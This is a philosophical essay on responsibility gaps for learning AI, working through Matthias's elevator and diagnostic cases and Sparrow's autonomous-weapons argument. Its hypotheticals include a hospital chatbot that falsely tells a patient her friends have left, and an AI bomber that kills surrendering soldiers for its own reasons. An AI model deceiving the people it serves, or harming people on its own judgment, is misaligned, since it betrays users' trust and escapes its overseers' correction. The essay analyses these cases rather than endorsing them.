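# Responsibility gaps and whether moral constraints can be placed on the designers of learning AI

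## What is a responsibility gap, and how does it bear on rules placed on designers?

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and someone seems to owe an answer for it, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) introduced the term for machines that learn. Most of the debate since has been about blame after an accident, but the gap also bears on the earlier question of whether moral rules such as "do not lie" or "do not kill" can bind a learning system's designers. Designers here are the people and companies that set the system's training goal, choose its data, train it, test it or release it.

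In an invented case, a hospital runs an advice system that talks with patients. Its designers trained it by trial and reward, using a scoring program to rate its answers and strengthening whatever scored well. They then locked the system so that it no longer changes with use. One patient, Ruth, tells it that a man from a charity wants the phone numbers of five people in her support group. The man is a fraudster with a false story ready for each of them. The system falsely replies that the five have left the group and changed their numbers. Ruth drops the matter and the fraudster never reaches them, but she goes through the next weeks of treatment without these friends because she believes they have gone. The case assumes that Ruth trusted the man too much for a plain warning to work, and that each of his five lies would have been about as grave as the one the system told her.

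No one told the system to lie. Before release the designers ran 10,000 test conversations and found no lie in any of them. The system now holds a million conversations a month, and at that volume a clean test leaves room for a good many lies. If the system lied once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 would come out clean about nine times in ten, and patients would still hear some ten lies a month. (Whether a machine can intend to deceive is a further question. A nurse who knowingly made the same statement would have lied, and that is enough for the case.)

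### Programmed and learned behavior

In a conventional program, someone has written the rule that produces each output. Matthias gives the example of expert systems, which apply a list of explicit rules to a problem such as finding the fault in a motor. Engineers can inspect and correct those rules at any time. If the hospital's system worked this way, the false statement to Ruth would come from a rule that somebody wrote, and the hospital could ask that person why they wrote it.

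Learned behavior has no such line behind it. A neural network, the kind of program that underlies today's chatbots, stores what it has learned in the strengths of its internal connections, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs improve. The trainers may be unable to state the rule that the network ends up following. Matthias describes elevators that learn during a week-long conference to wait at the 34th floor, and points out that a system that learns by trial and error must make errors to learn. Even written principles now enter a system through training. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has its chatbot Claude critique and revise its own responses against a written document. The elevators keep learning in service, whereas the designers of the hospital's system could test exactly the system that patients would use.

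### The control and knowledge conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, which usually means some control over it. She must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences of her action. She must also have been free to choose. Nobody coerced the hospital's designers, so the argument depends on the first two conditions, causal connection and knowledge.

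The control condition requires that a person had suitable control over what others hold her responsible for. The control need only be suitable because nobody controls everything that contributes to an outcome. The designers took no part in the conversation with Ruth, but they chose what to reward and what to test, and they could have withdrawn the system on any day. Matthias describes how control of ordinary machines usually passes from one party to another. The operating manual describes what the device will do, so the operator can predict its behavior and takes on responsibility for using it. If the device departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This arrangement is hard to apply to a learning system because no manual can list what the system will do.

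The knowledge condition requires that a person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what could come of it. The "should have known" part prevents people from escaping blame by not looking. What someone should have known depends partly on how much experience people had with the technology at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and saw it spread far faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept his ignorance as an excuse today, but few people then had any experience of worms. The hospital's designers did not know that their system would lie to Ruth, but it is harder to say whether they should have known that it would lie to someone.

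### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses, and the gap does not threaten all of them equally. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes three of them using the example of a laboratory scientist who drops a glass tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she dropped the tube on purpose, it is also fair to blame her. Either way, she had a duty beforehand to check the tube for cracks and make sure the room was properly sealed. In the hospital case, the designers' causal role is not in dispute, because they made the system and Ruth would not have heard the lie without it.

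Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, which they call the culpability gap. To be culpable is to be a fair target of blame or punishment for something that has happened. The gap opens when AI makes prediction and control so difficult that everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The engineer who trained the hospital's system, the colleague who tested it and the manager who bought it can each point to 10,000 clean conversations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses will put less effort into preventing harm, and that victims will find it harder to get compensation.

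A gap in moral accountability concerns answerability, which means owing others an explanation whether or not one is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because an opaque AI system produced it. Ruth's nurse is in the same position when Ruth asks why the system told her that her friends had left. The designers can describe how they trained the system, but that may not explain why it said this to her.

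Public accountability is narrower because it applies only to people with a public function, who must justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. Suppose the hospital is public and its supervisory board asks who decided how frank the system should be with patients. A contractor largely decided this by choosing what to reward, and the board never saw that choice. The gap results as much from outsourcing as from the neural network, which fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning.

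Their fourth gap concerns active responsibility, the forward-looking duty to promote certain goals and prevent certain harms. The gap opens when people with this duty do not recognize it, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfill it. Perhaps nobody at the hospital's contractor thought that preventing lies was part of the job, or perhaps they all knew it was but had no time for better tests before the launch date. Either failing could exist before the system spoke to any patient. Both presuppose that the duty exists, so this gap is quite unlike the culpability gap, in which nobody qualifies for blame.

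*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates blame from duty even more sharply. It argues that the responsibility gap does not change designers' duties, and that designers who cannot predict a system's decisions must think harder than other engineers about their possible effects.

Legal liability is a separate matter, because a court can order a company to pay for a harm without finding anyone blameworthy. Under strict liability, the victim does not even have to prove fault. Ruth might therefore receive compensation even if every designer is fully excused. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating a change in liability law as a complete answer, since it may leave the moral practices around the system unchanged.

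The sources disagree about how the gap relates to the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat many hands as an old source of culpability gaps, familiar from bureaucracies and companies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes the two problems. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. In a true responsibility gap, nobody is responsible. The hospital case could be either a problem of many hands or a true responsibility gap.

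### What a constraint is

Almost everyone thinks that lying is usually wrong, but a constraint against lying is stronger and odder than that. According to *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore, 2021), a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it forbids a person to perform one such act even to prevent two or more others from each performing a morally comparable one. The acts must be comparable because any theory might forbid one terrible lie told to prevent two small ones. This is why the six lies in the hospital case are about equally grave. A constraint against lying would have forbidden a clerk at the hospital to tell Ruth the same falsehood, even for the sake of the five.

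Theories that contain constraints are called deontological. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that some defenders of these theories treat the prohibitions as absolute, while others allow exceptions, above all to avert a catastrophe. Five frauds are not a catastrophe, so either kind of constraint could apply here. Portmore distinguishes infringing a constraint, which is doing the kind of thing it forbids, from violating it, which is doing so wrongly. The word "breach" can cover any act or event of the forbidden kind. The lie to Ruth is a breach in this sense, whether or not anybody did wrong.

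Constraints lead to what philosophers call the paradox of deontology. If lies are bad enough to forbid, why may a person not tell one lie to prevent five? Bruns (2021) finds two puzzles here. The puzzle about rationality is that a defender of constraints needs to name a value that minimizing the number of harms would not serve better. The puzzle about value is that when five people face serious harm, caring about anything other than reducing that harm can seem morally out of place.

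The usual reply makes constraints agent-relative. Jamie Buckland traces the idea to the philosopher Derek Parfit, for whom an agent-relative theory gives each person a different aim, such as "that I do not lie," while an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aim, such as "that there be fewer lies." On the agent-relative reading, the clerk and the fraudster each answer for their own honesty. The post *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* reports that deontologists often express this by saying that each agent has a special responsibility for their own actions, although the philosopher Tom Dougherty has disputed that constraints need to be agent-relative.

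The hospital has no such clerk. The fraudster would have been responsible for five of the six lies in the case, but it is unclear who was responsible for the sixth. A reply that rests on each person's responsibility for their own acts works only if someone is responsible for that lie, and if there is a responsibility gap, no one is.

### Placing the rule on the designers

One proposal is to place the constraint on the designers and not on the machine. This is appealing because a tool can't break rules, but the people who make it can. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, observes that protections against harm normally protect us from other agents, so a person struck by lightning has not had her rights infringed. She argues that if driverless cars are not moral agents, then anything we "require" of one is strictly a requirement on how people design it.

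Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that today's autonomous systems cannot have moral duties or respond to them, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine's act was justified. We can ask whether people were justified in programming the machine as they did and in deploying it, and once we have answered this for all the human actions, nothing remains to justify. Thoma (2022), in *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, similarly treats machines without moral agency as proxies that decide on behalf of people, who may be individual users or designers and regulators.

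In the hospital case, the rule would then roughly be that designers must not build or release a system that lies to patients, even if its lies would prevent more lies by others. The proposal addresses this rule to designers, whereas work by some developers and researchers concerns rules for the machine itself. Anthropic sets "hard constraints" that Claude should never cross. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains a constitution for an artificial "deontological agent" that rules out breaking a constraint to stop others from doing the same or worse. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, asks whether AI systems with such rules would be safe.

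The proposal works most smoothly when designers intend what their machine does, and Francis and Karhu confine their argument to such cases. Nobody intended the lie to Ruth. Nor was there a human operator in the conversation to take responsibility, a situation in which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) finds that the ordinary view of machines as tools breaks down. Learned behavior therefore puts an obstacle in the proposal's way:

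1. Designers are not responsible for the learned behavior of their systems.
2. A rule can bind only those who could be responsible for breaking it.
3. So a rule against lying does not bind designers when the lying is learned behavior.

"Responsible" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument, and blame responsibility is the sense that fits the debate. Step 1 draws support from Matthias's claim that makers of learning machines lack the control and foresight that blame requires, and from Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument about autonomous weapons. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises the same worry about current AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It argues that neither the developer nor the user can predict the agent's act, and that the AI is not a legal person whom a court could hold responsible. Step 2 relies on the idea that a duty is hardly a duty if nobody could ever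 be to blame for neglecting it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* comes close to this idea in holding that anyone with a duty is a candidate for blame if she fails in it.

Steps 1 and 2 are separate claims and need to be tested separately. Step 1 is about designers and depends partly on what they can foresee and control, while Step 2 is about moral rules in general, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever built a learning machine. A person could accept that the hospital's designers are blameless for the lie and still think they had a duty to prevent it. If both steps hold, the constraint binds either the system itself or no one.

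## Why does Matthias think designers are not responsible for what learning machines do?

The claim that designers are not responsible for what their systems learn to do goes back to a nine-page paper of 2004. Matthias wrote it about elevators, robot dogs and planetary rovers, but the reasoning is general. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
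2. With an ordinary machine someone usually has that control, because the operating manual passes it from the maker to the operator.
3. When a machine learns while it is in use, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over what it does.
4. Nobody else has enough control either.
5. Society will not give up such machines.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

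Premise 5 rules out the obvious way of closing the gap, which is to stop using the machines, but it is not needed to show that the gap exists. Matthias thinks that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify, and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone.

Matthias's argument depends on what counts as enough control. Borrowing from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, he requires that the person know the particular facts surrounding her action, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. He therefore treats knowledge as part of control, although most accounts list the two separately. Restating his argument in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) connect the two by saying that people who cannot predict what a learning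 robot will do cannot use such a prediction to choose a course of action, so they lack full control over the events that lead to the damage. But premise 1 requires only enough control, which someone can have without having full control.

The manual in premise 2 need not be written. Everyone knows what a candle does, so a person who burns down her house while using one properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since people don't expect candles to explode.

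### From coder to creator

Matthias supports premise 3 with a short history of programming, in which the programmer begins as a "coder" and ends as a "creator of software organisms." The coder writes every statement the machine executes. She can explain how the program works, other people can check her explanation, and any error is her own.

With an expert system, the designer loses control over the order of events. She writes facts and rules, but a built-in search procedure determines which of them to apply and when, and she may not know how it does so. Matthias regards this as a small loss because she can still read and correct the rules. With a neural network she can no longer do this, and can find out what it has learned only by feeding in test patterns and observing the output.

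A finished network at least stays the same between testing and use. As Matthias describes it, a system that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) does not, because it keeps exploring in the building or home where it works. The system therefore changes after the designer tests it, and she cannot aim to eliminate every error. The problem is milder for the hospital's advice system because its designers locked it before release.

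Genetic methods imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, a program generates random strings of "left" and "right," discards those that keep leading into walls, and recombines the more successful ones. Here the designer still decides what the symbols mean. In genetic programming, the program itself evolves, so code that no person wrote comes between the designer and the result. The last thing the designer loses is supervision. An autonomous agent, such as a program that roams the internet or a rover on another planet, acts where its designer cannot see it, and she may learn of a fault too late to intervene.

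Matthias describes all this as a gradual transfer of control from the designer to the machine and its environment. That seems right about who shapes the details, but the designer keeps more than his history suggests. Even in genetic programming, a person decides what counts as success. The strings that hit the walls die out because somebody wrote a rule that removes them. A person also decides whether to release the result, and whether an agent that works out of sight should report back or stop when something goes wrong. (Whether today's systems still fit his description is a separate, technical question.)

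### The elevator and the cancer classifier

In the better known of his cases, a high-rise has elevators that learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator changed its own parameters after installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this wait. It may be possible to prove that the algorithm will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but that would not have spared the executive this delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this specific behavior.

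An earlier experiment suggests how much a manufacturer could still know. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated ten-story building with four cars. They had to choose a goal, and they picked minimizing the sum of the squared waiting times, partly to encourage fair service. Squaring penalizes long waits heavily. A half-hour wait counts as much as 14,400 waits of fifteen seconds, but it would count as much as only 120 of them if the goal were to minimize the average wait. They also set some rules by hand, such as one that forbids a car to pass a floor where a passenger wants to get off.

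Crites and Barto then measured how many passengers waited longer than a minute. With downward traffic only, as in training, 0.07% of passengers waited that long under the better of their two controllers. The figure rose to 2.4% when they added a good deal of upward traffic, which was absent from training. This was a simulation, and a system that keeps learning among real passengers would be harder to predict. Still, they knew that some passengers would wait too long, roughly how many, and that unfamiliar traffic would increase the number. A manufacturer with the same knowledge could add a rule that no call may go unanswered for more than five minutes, without needing to know which passengers would otherwise wait too long.

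The other case comes from real medical research. *Lung cancer cell identification based on artificial neural network ensembles* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2002) describes a program that examines images of cells from needle biopsies. Several neural networks examine each cell, and the program classifies it as normal only if they all agree that it is. A second set of networks then classifies each remaining cell as normal or as one of four types of cancer, and the program uses their most common answer.

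Suppose that five networks each misjudge one cell in twenty and that their mistakes are independent. Under the unanimity rule, all five would pass the same cancer cell as normal only about once in three million times, but 23% of healthy cells would set off a false alarm from at least one network. An actual program would be less extreme, because real networks tend to share mistakes and the further sorting changes both figures. The rule still shifts the errors toward false alarms, and Zhou and colleagues designed it that way because missed cancers lead to deaths.

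Matthias imagines such a program in a poor rural area without an experienced pathologist. It tells a healthy person she has cancer, which causes her financial, practical and emotional trouble. He thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, as long as people clearly knew the machine's limitations beforehand. The programmer did everything possible to prevent the more dangerous error, and society as a whole has decided that the technology's benefits outweigh its risks.

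This is a good defense, but it is very different from that of the elevator's maker, who pleads ignorance. The programmer of the classifier knew that it would raise false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers. This defense justifies the decision as right, whereas an excuse removes blame for a wrong decision. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that designers escape responsibility because they lose control, since the programmer seems to have made a good choice.

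Matthias also rejects the suggestion that a human expert should check the diagnoses, because the program is meant for places where there is no expert. That seems too quick, since an expert elsewhere would need to see only the positive results. Matthias himself says that a false alarm is not immediately life-threatening, so there may be time to send the sample to a city.

### Unpredictable acts and unpredictable kinds of act

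The paper runs together three claims that need separate support:

- Nobody could predict the particular act, for example that this elevator would strand this man on this day.
- Nobody could predict the kind of act, for example that the elevator would sometimes strand people.
- Nobody had enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it did.

His cases strongly support the claim about particular acts but hardly support the claim about kinds. Elevator engineers routinely measure long waits, and the classifier's caution is known to cause false alarms. In another of his cases, a Mars rover learns which terrain is hard to cross by storing video images of ground it has already covered, and then falls into a hole. Nobody could have predicted that hole, but the rover has a navigation system because the ground on Mars has obstacles.

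Matthias's robot dog is the hardest case for this reading. He imagines an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, a toy that learns. It discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The galloping is new, and perhaps nobody at the factory had thought of it. The injury is less surprising, since any robot that moves around an apartment can run into a child.

Whether an act is of a foreseeable kind depends on how one describes it. "Galloping to save the battery" is too narrow a description for anyone to be expected to think of, while "something going wrong" is so broad that anyone could foresee it. A useful description identifies what the designer should guard against. "Running into someone" does this, because she can respond by limiting the robot's speed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes a similar view of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons,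 though it accepts that a responsibility gap may remain where the consequences are truly unforeseeable.

The hospital's designers could not have predicted what their system would say to Ruth. But they had checked 10,000 test conversations for lies, so they presumably knew that it might lie, though not how often or to whom.

Matthias argues that designers lack enough control over a learning machine because they cannot predict its particular acts. This follows only if enough control requires being able to predict each act, an assumption Matthias does little to defend. Much ordinary thinking about risk and negligence suggests that this requirement is too strong, because we often hold people responsible for dangers they created even if they did not know who would be hurt.

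### What Matthias concedes in his footnotes

He comes closest to defending the link in a footnote near the end of the paper. He allows that designers can predict statistically how their machines will behave. They might know, for example, that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance. But he says this doesn't guarantee against errors, and so isn't a useful answer to the question of responsibility.

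Matthias doesn't require such a guarantee in his own candle example. A candle maker cannot predict which candle will explode, but Matthias still holds the maker responsible when one does. He could reply that an exploding candle is flawed, whereas even a correctly built learning machine will make errors, because it learns by trying things out. This difference matters to whether the maker did something wrong. But it doesn't show that the maker of a learning machine is less able to predict a particular accident, since the candle maker cannot predict one either.

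A better reason to be wary of statistics is that designers can know how often a system will err without knowing what its errors will be. With elevators, the worst error in question is a long wait, but one bad answer in 100,000 from the hospital's system could be a harmless slip or fatal advice. Marino and Tamburrini discuss a branch of learning theory called "probably approximately correct" learning. For some tasks it can establish, say, that there is at least a 95% chance that the trained system will err on no more than 1% of new cases, as long as these come from the same source as the training examples. Even then, some of the rare errors could be disastrous. For many tasks no such guarantee is available, so designers have to rely on tests, which are informative only if the test examples resemble the conditions of use.

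Matthias concedes in a footnote to the elevator case that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators of this type if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point," but it bears directly on his argument. A manufacturer can warn only of dangers it knows about, so the concession presupposes that this kind of failure is foreseeable. The manufacturer also controls the sale, so if the sale was reckless, there is a case for tracing responsibility for the executive's half-hour delay back to the earlier decision to sell.

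A warning could also partly restore the arrangement that premise 2 describes. The manual would list the kinds of failure to expect instead of every movement the elevators might make, and an owner who read it and then installed them would be accepting the risk of those failures.

Matthias replies in the same footnote that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. That is doubtful for ordinary elevators. Crites and Barto compared their controllers with several conventional ones, including a type similar to those in many buildings. With downward traffic only, passengers waited an average of 21.4 seconds under that conventional controller and 14.7 seconds under the better of the learned ones. People could tolerate that difference, although it might be larger in the building Matthias has in mind, which has ninety floors and sixteen elevators. But the conventional controller also kept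 more passengers waiting over a minute (1.12% against 0.07%), so a manufacturer might have good reason to sell the learning elevator. If so, that reason would again justify the sale without depending on any loss of control.

A different problem arises from the paper's opening footnote, where Matthias says he will not usually need to distinguish moral from legal responsibility, including liability. Marino and Tamburrini object that this applies the control requirement too broadly. The law has long made people pay for harm even when there is no clear causal chain and no one is plainly to blame. Parents can be liable for what their children do, and owners for what their pets do. Producers can be liable on the principle that whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens. For compensation, then, Matthias is wrong that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge the gap.

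The objection does not apply to moral blame, and Marino and Tamburrini themselves say that a gap based on lack of control concerns only moral responsibility. Matthias also separates moral from legal responsibility when he has to, remarking that one can ask who is morally responsible for the elevator even where the law finds nobody liable. His argument is best read as being about moral blame, and Step 1 of the argument about designers requires that reading.

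### Ordinary accidents

Before he discusses learning machines, Matthias points out that harms for which nobody is responsible are nothing new. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society shares the cost, as it often does through taxes and insurance. One could fairly ask why society should not do the same when the vehicle has learned to steer itself.

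Part of his answer is that such cases are becoming more common as people depend more on learning machines, and he fears for the consistency of society's moral framework. But more accidents of a familiar kind might only call for more insurance. He also doesn't think that AI is the main source of harm that nobody answers for. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he said that the responsibility gap was still unsolved and widening, but that societies had already "sleepwalked" into a much bigger one. His examples included Apple's tax dispute and chemical companies that resist regulation. These seem to be a different problem, since people at those companies made decisions that they could be asked to defend, while in the cases from his 2004 paper there is supposedly nobody who could fairly be asked to do so.

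A space agency that loses its own rover chose to run the risk, but the executive and the patient with the false diagnosis did not, and a company may be making money from the machine that harmed them. That is a strong reason to make the company compensate them, though not yet a reason to blame anyone.

The most distinctive feature seems to be that the machine selects what to do. Matthias writes that the erroneous behavior "must be attributed to the machine itself," and not to its designer or operator. Nobody expects a sandstorm to justify itself, but when a system tells Ruth that her friends have left, she naturally wants to know who decided that she should hear this. The comparison also fails for designers, because no one arranges for a sandstorm, whereas Matthias says that the creator of a system that learns in use "must explicitly permit" its errors. The creator makes that decision in advance,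 knowing that errors will come, and other people can ask her to defend it.

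## What does Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons add?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a machine that causes harm while working perfectly, unlike Matthias's elevators and rovers, which cause harm by going wrong. A pilotless aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The attack doesn't result from mistaken identity or confused orders, and the aircraft knows what the bombs will do. It also has reasons for attacking. It might consider guarding prisoners too great a burden, or want to frighten the soldiers looking on, or to avenge robots that the enemy destroyed. None of these reasons would justify the attack. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when an AI directs the aircraft.

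Sparrow does not claim that the weapons of 2007 could do this. He thinks cruise missiles that find their own way to a target raise no new questions about responsibility. He is thinking of later weapons that have something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise these by learning. He explains in a note that the aircraft need not literally contain the reasons he lists, which may be an observer's interpretation of a calculation that weighs battlefield factors.

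### The programmer

Sparrow accepts that the programmers are responsible if they were negligent. If they were not, he gives two reasons not to hold them responsible. The first is that the manufacturer may have disclosed that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. This is much like Matthias's operating manual, and it transfers responsibility to someone else without removing it. It may not transfer all of it, because the surrendering soldiers never saw the warning, and a company that sold cars with unreliable brakes would still deserve blame even if it had told the buyers.

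Sparrow's more important reason for not holding the programmers responsible is the system's capacity to choose. An autonomous system can make choices other than those its programmers "predicted and encouraged," and if it learns, its decisions may reflect its experience as much as its original program. At some point, he argues, the programmers are no longer responsible for outcomes they could neither control nor predict. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

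Predicting a choice is different from encouraging it. The hospital's designers might predict an occasional lie while doing their best to discourage lying. They might also encourage lies they didn't predict. For example, if their scoring program gave high marks to answers that reassured patients, training would favor comforting falsehoods.

The comparison with parents of grown children works largely because adults are responsible for themselves. If a thirty-year-old woman commits fraud, she is responsible and her parents are not. Sparrow denies that the aircraft can be responsible, so the main reason for excusing the parents does not apply to its programmers. Parents also have to let their children go, whereas nobody has to release a bomber. The designers of the hospital's system resemble such parents even less, because they could withdraw it at any time, so it never left their care.

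Parents can share the blame even when the child is an adult. A father who gives a gun to a grown son he knows to be violent is partly to blame for the shooting. Sparrow allows for this in another note, saying that people can be responsible for the circumstances in which someone else acts, or for assisting, though he maintains that the agent is still the author of the act. That seems right, but it still leaves designers responsible for a good deal, since they create both the agent and much of its circumstances.

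### The commanding officer

Sparrow thinks the officer is rightly held responsible for the use of ordinary weapons. Artillery shells sometimes land off target. An officer who orders the guns to fire accepts that risk, and she remains responsible for the decision if a shell kills the wrong people. Sparrow grants that the same may be true of an autonomous weapon if its "autonomy" means only that nobody can always predict what it will do.

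Sparrow argues that a weapon's autonomy means more than a risk of hitting the wrong target. If that were all it meant, weapons would become less accurate as they became more autonomous, whereas armies hope that autonomous weapons will hit the right targets more reliably than shells do. Autonomous weapons differ because they choose their own targets, and an officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. Sparrow concludes that once the weapon is really choosing, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for the deaths.

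This step is not very secure. Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious." An officer can also control a great deal without determining each choice. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* gives the example of Captor, an American undersea mine from the late 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. The mine selected the target, but naval commanders decided where and when to lay it, and Schieman holds them responsible for keeping the danger to civilian ships low. Sparrow could reply that Captor only recognized a sound and had no aims of its own.

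### The machine

Sparrow argues that to be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. So a machine can be responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing it. He considers docking its wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks and destroying it, but he thinks none of these would be a punishment unless the machine suffered. The suffering would also have to move us. A victim's relative who asked whether the punishment was severe enough would not be satisfied to hear that nobody had oiled the machine's gears. If we learned that another aircraft had dropped the bombs for which we punished the machine, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it something.

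In Sparrow's view, a machine that met this test would be a person. Its destruction in battle would matter as much as the death of a soldier, so sending it to war in place of human soldiers would no longer spare anyone. He doubts that machines will ever meet the test and is confident that none will for the foreseeable future.

The link between responsibility and suffering is open to doubt. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a military robot could be blameworthy without feeling pain. The robot would need "machine guilt," a state that registers that it has done wrong and how seriously, and that changes its later behavior when people criticize it. Whether this is blame or only repair depends on what blame is for. Correcting the robot may be enough if the purpose is to prevent a repetition, but not if blame expresses resentment toward someone who could have cared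 about the victims and didn't. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that the importance of such reactions is a key question in the debate about responsibility gaps.

### Child soldiers and the middle zone

Sparrow holds that the machine is autonomous enough to release the people around it from responsibility, but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. These verdicts can look inconsistent, and he uses child soldiers to explain how they could both be true. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the people who sent him do not fully control what he does. But he doesn't understand the full moral significance of killing, so he is not fit to be punished. This problem doesn't depend on children being unreliable. Sparrow remarks that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height.

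From this, Sparrow derives a zone between tools and persons. A tool such as a rifle has no autonomy, so if anyone is responsible for the harm it does, it is the person who used it. Persons answer for their own acts and have moral claims on others. Beings in the zone between have something like goals of their own but lack the moral understanding to answer for pursuing them. The zone's boundaries with tools and with persons are both blurred. Sparrow can easily imagine machines entering the zone but has trouble imagining them becoming persons.

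The comparison with child soldiers makes it plausible that the zone exists, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody is responsible for what happens there. Most people would blame a warlord who arms children for the killings that follow. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, blame the warlord too, although they accept that there is such a zone. Sparrow himself says that using child soldiers is wrong partly because it gives life-and-death decisions to people who cannot answer for them, and the adults who give children those decisions can be held responsible for doing so.

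Animals raise a similar difficulty. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, Oimann (2023) reports that the philosopher Sebastian Köhler compares AI systems with police dogs and racehorses. A police dog has desires and makes choices that its handler did not dictate, yet if it bites a bystander, people ask what the handler did. Sparrow could class dogs with tools, but he would then need to say what a machine must have, besides desires of its own, to fall in the middle zone.

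### Whether to use such weapons

Sparrow's argument limits what armies may do. He holds that people can fight a just war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The requirement also has a practical basis, because rules against war crimes would have little force if there were nobody to prosecute. It allows for accidents but excludes weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people they kill.

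A government could try to meet the requirement by declaring the commanding officer responsible for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow rejects this because it risks punishing officers for things they could not control. Using highly autonomous weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong unless someone can justly be held responsible for their decisions.

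Matthias, by contrast, thinks it is unrealistic to expect society to give up learning machines. That is a prediction, so it is compatible with Sparrow's claim about what people should do. Sparrow himself expects strong pressure to use autonomous weapons, because combat will become too fast for human approval and enemies will attack the communication links that supervision depends on. He also expects that once one country has weapons that need no supervision, others will have a powerful incentive to follow. Matthias can point to the patients that a diagnostic program helps, whereas Sparrow's requirement is about killing in war. Extending that requirement to false diagnoses or lies would take a further argument.

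Sparrow derives a duty from a gap in blame, and this is the part of his argument that matters most for rules placed on designers. He argues that nobody should launch the aircraft because nobody could fairly be blamed for the bombing. This is consistent with the idea that a rule can bind only people who could be responsible for breaking it, because an officer who launches the aircraft is responsible for the launch. A similar rule might forbid designers to release a system if nobody could answer for its lies, but that would be a rule about releasing systems, not a rule against lying.

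Sparrow's conclusion also makes it harder to excuse the officer. If he is right, she does wrong by launching the weapon if she knows what kind it is, and it is hard to see why she should then escape all blame for the massacre that follows.

### Unpredictability and the system's own ends

Sparrow's artillery example implies that unpredictability, which is Matthias's reason for releasing designers, is not enough. Nobody can predict exactly where a shell will land, yet the officer stays responsible. For Sparrow, what removes other people's responsibility is that the act stems from the agent's own ends. (He does not keep the two grounds entirely apart, since he also mentions prediction when he releases the programmers.)

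The hospital's designers could have estimated how often their system would lie, which answers Matthias's argument but not Sparrow's. By Sparrow's argument, if the system lied to Ruth for ends of its own, the designers would not be responsible for the lie, even if they had accurately forecast one lie in 100,000 conversations. But if the system has no ends of its own, his argument gives no reason to excuse them, however much the lie surprised them.

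A weapon's unpredictability may even be a reason to blame the commanders who authorize it. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders must be able to foresee reasonably well what a weapon will do, and that if they authorize one nobody can reliably understand, they are culpable because they disregarded their obligation to minimize harm.

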